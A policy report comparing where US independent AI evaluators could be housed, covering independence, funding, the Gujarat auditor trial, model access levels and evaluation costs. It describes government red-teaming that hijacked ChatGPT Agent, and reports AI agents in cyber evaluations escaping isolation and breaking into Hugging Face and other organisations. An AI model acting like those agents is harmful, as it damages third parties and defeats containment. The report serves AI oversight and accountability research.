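# Where to House Independent AI Evaluators: A New Federal Agency, an Expanded NIST Center, Public Laboratories and University Consortia Compared

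## What an independent AI evaluator does and where one could be placed

An independent AI evaluator is an organization that tests or audits AI systems and is not controlled by the companies that build them. The main one in the US government is a small center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Outside government, nonprofit groups and commercial firms do similar work under contract with developers. No federal law requires companies to submit models to any of these evaluators. In 2026, after one company's AI agents broke into another company's systems, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that would change this, though the bills assign the testing to different institutions.

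The argument over where to put such a body dates from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke licenses when necessary. Congress did not create one. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST the same year, with the power to test models but not license them. Biden's executive order on AI is now defunct, according to AGORA's entry on the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, but the institute still exists under a different name. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill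 to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That autumn it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Five different jobs

Altman was asking for licensing, and the institute did testing. Oversight of AI can also include auditing, certification and the investigation of incidents.

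An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2025, specialists at the NIST center attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

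An *audit* checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. It may include evaluations of the model, but it also examines the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine governance records, information security and staff interviews as well as software. The auditor's relationship to the company matters as much as what the audit covers. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, distinguish audits by the company itself, by a customer or other contract partner, and by ostensibly independent parties. They cite as a warning the case of HireVue, a hiring-software vendor that brought in the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. The public received a conflicted account of the results because HireVue managed their publication.

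*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organization has met a standard, so that buyers need not repeat the check. It covers only what the standard covers. AI has little comparable to aircraft certification. The face-recognition company Clearview AI made a similar kind of claim when it advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group, based on a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that the claim left out the legal and ethical disputes over how Clearview had collected its photographs.

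*Licensing* means that a company may not sell or release a product without permission. The Food and Drug Administration requires this permission for medical devices that use AI. It can legally refuse, but Raji and colleagues found that it largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks, which were based on limited, retrospective data.

*Incident investigation* starts after something has gone wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board has analyzed crashes of self-driving cars, and in November 2026 House Republicans proposed a similar body, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, to look for the causes of major attacks and recommend remedies. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would create no civil or criminal liability.

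One institution need not do all five jobs. For cars, one federal agency runs the crash tests and writes the safety standards, while the transportation board investigates accidents. Private firms audit company accounts, and a board under government oversight accredits the firms. Separating some of the jobs also keeps an agency from judging its own decision, as it would if it licensed a model and then investigated that model's failure.

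### One test, from notice to report

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, unveiled in late June 2026, shows how testing before release can work and who makes each decision. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, lets a developer ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using a threshold set by a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize licensing or preclearance. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it was not yet due when OpenAI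 unveiled GPT-5.6.

OpenAI began by telling the government about its plans and what the new models could do. Officials then asked it to limit early access to a small, vetted group. OpenAI agreed but argued publicly that such an arrangement should not become normal practice. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports these events. OpenAI also gave the government the partners' names, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, citing Reuters.

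The NIST center did the testing, although the order names its parent agency only as one of those to consult. The center ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions. What evaluators receive depends on the agreement each developer has negotiated with the center. According to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other agencies may take part. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

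The Commerce Department, not the evaluators, ended the hold by approving the public launch after the extra tests, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, citing Axios. The order gave no official the power to block a release, but OpenAI, which had a great deal at stake in Washington, waited for approval anyway. The Decoder also noted that there were no binding standards for releasing such models, so nobody outside the process could say what results GPT-5.6 needed to pass.

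The last step is the report. In 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during a limited period of early access. They gave Anthropic the findings before the release, and NIST published a summary with a longer technical report. The two institutes did the same for OpenAI's o1 model that December. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a story from November, reports that by August 2026 Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. The center and the officials above it decide whether anyone besides the developer learns what the evaluators found.

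### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Developers test their models heavily and know more about them than any outsider. But a company racing to release a product must also judge whether the product is too dangerous to release, which Brundage and colleagues call a "structural conflict of interest". They describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to keep a launch date. They also mention groupthink, which can occur without bad faith. Many of them work for organizations that perform outside assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the conclusion. However, the older cases in Raji and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their account, Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that turned out to be central to its product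 plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

Selective disclosure is a separate problem because it can undermine even honest testing. Readers of a company's safety report rarely learn the exact test conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Hiring an outside evaluator does not solve this if the company keeps control of the terms. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, since the government also runs tests, but the claim fairly describes most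 of what the public gets to read.

In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the Hugging Face attack in particular strengthened the push for legislation.

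These incidents strengthen the case for outside scrutiny because the testing itself was the hazard, and the company that ran the test was slow to notice. They do not show that an outside evaluator would have done better. Anyone who tests a model's ability to attack computers has to contain the model, and a government center or a university could also misconfigure a test.

Outsiders have found flaws that developers missed. Besides the ChatGPT Agent flaws, OpenAI credits Britain's AI Security Institute with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on its safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. The institute had unusual help, including model versions without certain guardrails. Most outsiders work from public products, and Brundage and colleagues concede that assessors without a conflict of interest often lack the access they need to judge a risk.

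### The possible hosts

The host is the institution inside which an evaluator sits. Five kinds are under discussion in the United States.

- **The NIST center.** Congress could leave it as it is, or give it a statute, a larger staff and more money.
- **A new federal agency.** Congress would create it for this purpose, with its own leadership and whatever powers the law grants, possibly including the licensing that Altman proposed.
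- **Public laboratories.** These include the national laboratories of the Department of Energy and other federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which a contractor or university runs for a government sponsor.
- **University consortia.** New York launched a state program at Binghamton University in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. It can study only what companies disclose publicly, a gap that Engadget points out in *New York will independently test AI models*.
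- **Private auditors under public supervision.** The Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have a Commerce Department official license independent organizations to assess developers. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and have a federal clearinghouse assign the auditor, so that the developer cannot choose it.

### Four measures, and a separate question of power

*Independence* is the obvious measure. An evaluator has to be independent of politicians and funders as well as the developer, because any of them can influence it. AP reported in November that officials at the NIST center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This worried critics who fear the center's findings could change to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring the center more prominence and money.

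*Technical capacity* means the people, computing power and access needed to test a frontier model properly, along with security clearances for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

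*Funding* covers the amount, the source and how easily it can be cut off. The NIST center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP. A fee on developers could raise much more, but it could make the evaluator less independent if developers can withhold it.

*Accountability* means that someone checks the evaluator. The best argument for including it is NIST's own record. The agency tested face-recognition software for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups, so it missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, exposed the omission. An evaluator can make this kind of mistake even if it is independent of vendors, so outsiders need to be able to see what it measures.

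Legal authority is a separate question from where to house an evaluator, because Congress could give it to almost any host. The NIST center has tested dozens of models without the power to require developers to submit them. The FDA has that power over medical devices but has relied on the companies' data. Gottheimer's own bill, which he introduced on November 10 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would not create a new agency. It would require developers to give the NSA access before deployment for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the company could deploy without waiting for the review.

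OpenAI has changed its position on which body should host the evaluator, but it still wants testing to be mandatory. In June 2026 it called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the NIST center, together with independent audits. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, saw both real safety concerns and business interest in this proposal, since mandatory reviews favor companies that can afford them. Congress had not settled the matter by the end of the year. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) summarizes Politico reporting that Lori Trahan, the Frontier Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill and might advance it without her Republican partner.

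## Independence from developers, from politicians and from funders

Calling an evaluator independent means little unless we say whom it is independent of. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, a study of regulatory agencies in Western Europe, define political independence as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without politicians' threats or inducements, and without considering politicians' preferences. The same definition can be applied to developers and funders. An evaluator is independent of developers if their threats, inducements and preferences don't affect what it decides to test, conclude and publish. It is independent of funders if those decisions are equally unaffected by whoever supplies its money, computers or staff. Funders need a separate category because they may be foundations or cloud-computing companies as well as developers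 or governments.

This definition is strict because it covers preferences. An official who softens a finding because she guesses her minister would dislike it is not independent, even if the minister never contacted her.

A body can easily have one kind of independence and lack another. A private auditor may have nothing to fear from the White House but lose its client after a harsh report. No developer controls the NIST center, but it answers to the Commerce Department and, lately, to a White House office. A university program can be free of both developers and politicians and still depend on whoever supplies its computers. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how the Swiss Competition Commission worked largely free of politicians, but this was not enough to make it credible in the newspapers. The paper suggests that the commission also had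 to look independent of the industries it regulated.

Gilardi and Maggetti argue that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one that depends heavily on politicians should be highly independent of industry. If they are right, shielding an AI evaluator from the White House could leave it more exposed to developers. But this reasoning holds only if politicians and industry want different things. An administration eager for American companies to release models quickly could put the same pressure on an evaluator as the companies do.

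### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is what a statute, charter or contract guarantees. Actual independence, which political scientists often call *de facto* independence, is shown by how an evaluator behaves when someone powerful wants a different answer.

Researchers measure formal independence by scoring legal provisions, such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and the source of the budget. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, fitted a statistical model to data from 175 agencies. The best single item for distinguishing more independent agencies from less independent ones was whether the head could hold another public office. A fixed term and an explicit statement of independence also helped, but the source of the agency's money was almost useless. That result concerns only how legal provisions tend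 to go together, so money may still have influence in practice.

Actual independence is harder to measure. Hanretty and Koop used the careers of 321 heads of 87 agencies as a proxy. They calculated how often each agency changed heads, and how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure. The rule of law in the country also mattered, and so did the number of political actors whose agreement the government needed to act.

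Maggetti concluded in *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In Gilardi and Maggetti's data on 16 regulators, formal independence explains only about 5% of the variation in practical independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's had strong legal protection but little independence in practice.

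It would be misleading to treat this as a flat contradiction.

The estimated relationship was positive but very uncertain, and sixteen regulators are too few to detect a moderate effect. Hanretty and Koop studied far more agencies but used a cruder measure, turnover, which cannot directly identify heads who keep their jobs by complying. They looked for such heads and found little sign of them. Only 26 heads had lasted 12 years or more, and 18 of those ran agencies where no change of government had brought in a new head. The two studies suggest that legal protection helps but guarantees little. Both cover European regulators, most of them older and more powerful than any AI evaluator.

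The cases in Hanretty and Koop show how governments remove agency heads. Outright dismissal is rare. Greece's new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator in 2004, but most heads resign first, and the largest group do not get a second term. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of the competition authority, after he fought with ministers over aggressive action against former state-owned utilities. A rule against dismissal would not have helped him, but a single long, nonrenewable term might have, since a head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. American law may also offer less protection than it once did. The Federation of American Scientists expects *Trump v. Slaughter*, a recent Supreme Court decision, to erode the independence of federal agencies.

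An independent agency can still do its job badly. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent both formally and in practice, and it had more than 2,500 staff. Gilardi and Maggetti point out that critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

### Five things to check

Anyone comparing possible hosts can break independence into five parts and check each one twice, in the documents and in the record.

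| Part | In the statute or contract | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chooses the evaluator, and who can reject it | Whether developers drop evaluators after harsh reports |
| Pay | Where the money comes from, and whether the amount is fixed before the results | How much income comes from one source, and whether cuts follow unwelcome findings |
| Dismissal | The head's term, the grounds for removal and the rules on reappointment | Early departures, especially after a change of government |
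| Publication | Who can edit, delay or veto a report | How many finished evaluations the public can read |
| Careers | Waiting periods between jobs, and limits on outside posts and shares | How many staff come from developers or leave for them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favorable auditor. Companies would have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft but no influence over its conclusions. This distinction is sensible, although developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree about whether a sentence states a fact or a conclusion.

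The last row concerns the revolving door, the movement of people between an overseer and the organizations it oversees. Gilardi and Maggetti count frequent moves to industry or politics as a sign of weak independence. They assume this in their measure and do not test whether officials who move treat their past or future employers more gently. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to embarrass it. But she might also impress a future employer by finding serious flaws, and a former employee of the developer may know where to look for them.

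Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for staff moving between developers and evaluators in either direction. These periods are a problem in a small field because people who know how to test frontier models are unavailable while they wait. An evaluator could instead keep new staff away from their former employer's models and require them to sell their shares in the company. These rules would address old loyalties but not the hope of a future job with a developer.

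### Why developers' choice of evaluator could produce leniency

Selection and pay are the parts that private auditing puts most at risk. The argument that developers should control neither has five premises:

1. A developer prefers a favorable report to an unfavorable one.
2. It can choose its evaluator and decline to hire that evaluator again.
3. The evaluator wants the repeat business.
4. Nobody is likely to catch a lenient report and impose a penalty larger than the value of that business.
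5. Evaluators respond to these incentives, whether or not they mean to.

It follows that evaluators will, on average, be more lenient when developers choose and pay them than when someone else does. An evaluator can be lenient without committing fraud, by running fewer tests, accepting the developer's choice of benchmark or describing an ambiguous result generously.

Developers do not always prefer good news from evaluators. They have good reasons to want bad news in private, and OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent. Their preference for good news is likely to be stronger when the report is public or could delay a launch.

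Auditing researchers also disagree about how the incentives work. Some, led by the psychologist Max Bazerman, have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If the problem is mainly psychological, changing who pays might achieve little. A field experiment in India tested whether changing who pays makes a difference.

### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests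 that auditors often did not take them.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change these arrangements. They randomly assigned all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, 233 to a treatment group and 240 to the old system.

For two years, plants in the treatment group had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

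Near the end of the trial, the same colleges also checked some control plants and found that auditors under the old system had greatly underreported violations. For particulate matter, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

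The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the treatment plants than at the control plants, so recruiting more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement. The new incentives also overcame the auditors' ties to their clients, though the psychological account might have predicted that those ties would be too strong.

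Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure because a few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

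The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit.

The trial cannot show which change reduced pollution or improved reporting, because every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its introduction separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency if no outside party assigned the auditors.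 The trial is therefore weak evidence for a reform that only moves auditors' pay into a central pool.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The finding about audit firms that worked under both systems is the most applicable to AI evaluation, because it concerns how professionals respond to a client who can replace them, which is not specific to pollution. The size of the effect may not carry over. Gujarat's auditors were often selling reports without doing the measurements, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators.

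Checking the evaluators' work would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could visit the same pipe with the same equipment and compare readings. A second team of AI evaluators could rerun a fixed benchmark on the same version of a model, but two skilled teams trying to break a model's safeguards may find different flaws even if neither is lenient. The second team would also need the same access as the first.

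Forty-two audit firms worked in the trial's first year, and more firms wanted the assigned work than there were plants to audit. A lottery for AI evaluators might have only two or three qualified candidates, and conflicts of interest could rule some of them out. The small pool matters less because the lottery itself is not essential. The important thing for the auditor's incentives is that the plant could not choose or dismiss it. A public body could appoint an AI evaluator directly, or assign one through a clearinghouse, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

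The small number of developers probably makes the incentive problem worse, because an evaluator with few possible clients could lose much of its income if one left. A shortage of evaluators should reduce the problem, since a developer cannot easily replace the only team able to test for a particular danger. But a developer can respond to a demanding evaluator by going without one, which Gujarat's plants could not legally do.

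Plants in the trial cleaned up because honest reports could lead to penalties. An honest AI report might matter to customers, investors or insurers even without the threat of penalties, especially if it is public, but the trial did not test whether publicity can replace a regulator's power to punish.

### Reputation, repeated dealings and access

One of the main arguments for letting developers hire their evaluators is that an evaluator known for easy approvals would soon find its approval worthless. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors. But they also note that American experience suggests that even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to keep reporting reliably accurate. They cite research on credit rating agencies paid by the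 companies they rate, whose ratings differed more from those of an investor-paid agency when they had more business at stake. Reputation disciplines an evaluator only if readers can eventually tell that a report was wrong, which is difficult when the evidence is confidential.

An evaluator that returns to the same developer learns its systems and wastes less time, and frequent replacement would lose that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues accept this point and suggest that complex audits may need assignments longer than a year. This supports long appointments, but it does not justify letting the developer decide whether to renew them. Rotation alone is not enough either. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit one plant, but this made little difference when the plant could choose the next firm.

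The most difficult objection is that evaluators need the developer's cooperation. The developer has to provide the model, explain how it works and answer questions, and it may offer less to an evaluator it regards as hostile, so evaluators have a practical reason to maintain good relations. Changing who pays an evaluator would not make it independent if the developer can still withdraw access. The NIST center has the same problem because its agreements with developers are voluntary.

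Gujarat used the law to give auditors access to plants. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, although roughly 30% of the plants in the trial still submitted none in a given year, often claiming that they were exempt. An AI evaluator with guaranteed funding and a protected head would still need some legal right to access the models, or developers could limit what it could find.

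## Technical capacity: access, staff, computing power and secrets

An evaluator's findings depend first on how much access the developer allows. Researchers describe this access with terms borrowed from software testing. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. With *white-box* access, it can also inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and the calculations the model performs on each input. *Grey-box* access gives the evaluator only some of this internal information. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added the term *outside-the-box* access for information about how a company built, tested and deployed the model.

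### What each level of access can establish

Ordinary queries can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, such as write working attack code. They are much worse at showing that it can't, because nobody can test every possible input and evaluators may have missed the right prompt. Casper and colleagues add that an outsider who sees only outputs can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

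Auditors still have good reason to use queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries produce concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It treats them as the minimum for an informative audit but does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

The next level of access is a version of the model without safeguards. When a public product refuses a request, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have carried it out. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The evaluator can then estimate how much harm could result if the safeguards failed. According to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee, the NIST center's agreements also waive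 the developers' terms of service so that the center's staff may attack the models. University researchers often lack that legal protection.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces can show whether a model failed at a task or refused to attempt it, and they sometimes contain dangerous reasoning that doesn't appear in the final answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes traces and helpful-only versions as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

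Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune, since a criminal could fine-tune them too. An evaluator with about this level of access may also see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which allows more accurate estimates than counting sampled answers.

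With full access to the weights, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a forbidden answer instead of guessing. It can also alter the model's internal activity directly. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that input-output testing missed. The evaluator doesn't need to possess the weights to do this. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like through an interface but can't copy anything. A host therefore doesn't need to store and secure every company's weights.

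Training records can show what hazardous material a model learned from and whether its training data included test questions. If the company keeps careful accounts of its computing power, the records can also reveal a large training run that it never mentioned. Internal test results show whether the company published only its best results.

Interviews with staff show how people make decisions in practice. A written policy may require a safety team to approve every release, but an evaluator probably has to ask the team whether it had two months or two days for the review.

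While METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the company gave it data on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not rule out a rate as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

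METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only chat access to the models would have had little basis for that disagreement.

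Few evaluators get this much access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the model, with queries for a minor update and white-box access for a large jump in capability. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluator has tested the model, and at present the developer usually does.

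### What deeper scrutiny costs

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Assurance | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
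| Moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive documents, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years; white-box access, all relevant records and staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

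In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that limited audits were achievable, high assurance was very difficult and the top level was infeasible. They want moderate assurance for the most advanced developers. The NIST center's $10 million a year would pay for at most ten moderate-assurance audits, leaving nothing for its other work. Most of the more than 40 evaluations the center had completed by May were probably much narrower.

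### Time, computing power and staff

METR's standard test of an AI agent usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first connect the model to software that gives it tools, then adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks so that it doesn't fail for trivial reasons. They run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that in practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model got its score by cheating.

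Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most one week, barely enough to run an existing test suite and with no time to design a test for whatever is new about the model. Under the European code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, close to the 30-day maximum in Trump's June order.

Evaluators have to examine every step an agent takes as well as its final answer, which adds to their work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that an agent can book the correct flight and still make a huge mistake along the way.

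Computing costs depend heavily on the test, but developers' own use gives a sense of scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents' work worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Ten evaluators using agents at the median rate for 250 days a year would use $6 million worth, more than half of the NIST center's annual budget. The comparison is crude because testing models is different work from building them.

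Evaluators don't always pay such prices. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and tokens, the units in which companies bill for model use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Free access and tokens save a nonprofit a great deal of money, but they also let the developer influence how much testing the evaluator can afford.

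An evaluation can require few people. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work, mainly on one question at one company. A program covering every major developer might need only dozens of evaluators, but they would have to understand frontier research well enough to argue with the people doing it.

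AI developers want to hire the people evaluators need and can pay them far more. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, stops at just under $200,000 in 2026, and NIST's own pay bands have much the same ceiling. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised research jobs at base salaries above $300,000, plus company shares. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

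The Office of Personnel Management can approve "critical pay" above normal federal limits for a position that is exceptionally hard to fill, up to about $250,000, or more with the president's written approval. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can also borrow staff for a few years from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, which can keep paying them. These rules help a small center recruit a few senior people, but they don't close the pay gap with industry for a whole team. A private or university host can set its own salaries, though it can't offer shares in a frontier developer, and doing so would create a conflict of interest.

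### Why test suites wear out

A well-equipped evaluator can fall behind within months even if it keeps all its staff. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a human eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

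By May, METR's task suite was too easy to measure an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR added the model to its chart but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. With so few tasks, a single broken one can noticeably shift the result. METR could tell that the model was near or beyond the limit of the test, but could not measure how far beyond.

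Long tasks are expensive to add to an evaluation. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of its tasks and times them. One attempt at a 16-hour task takes two full working days. Several people have to try it before the average time is reasonably reliable, and some will fail.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. METR estimated how long these longer tasks would take humans. Open-ended tasks are harder to score because a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research idea is good.

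In an experiment included in the update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Developers are already using AI to build models faster, so evaluators could fall further behind if they still have to write their tests by hand. This was one experiment, and later models may do better.

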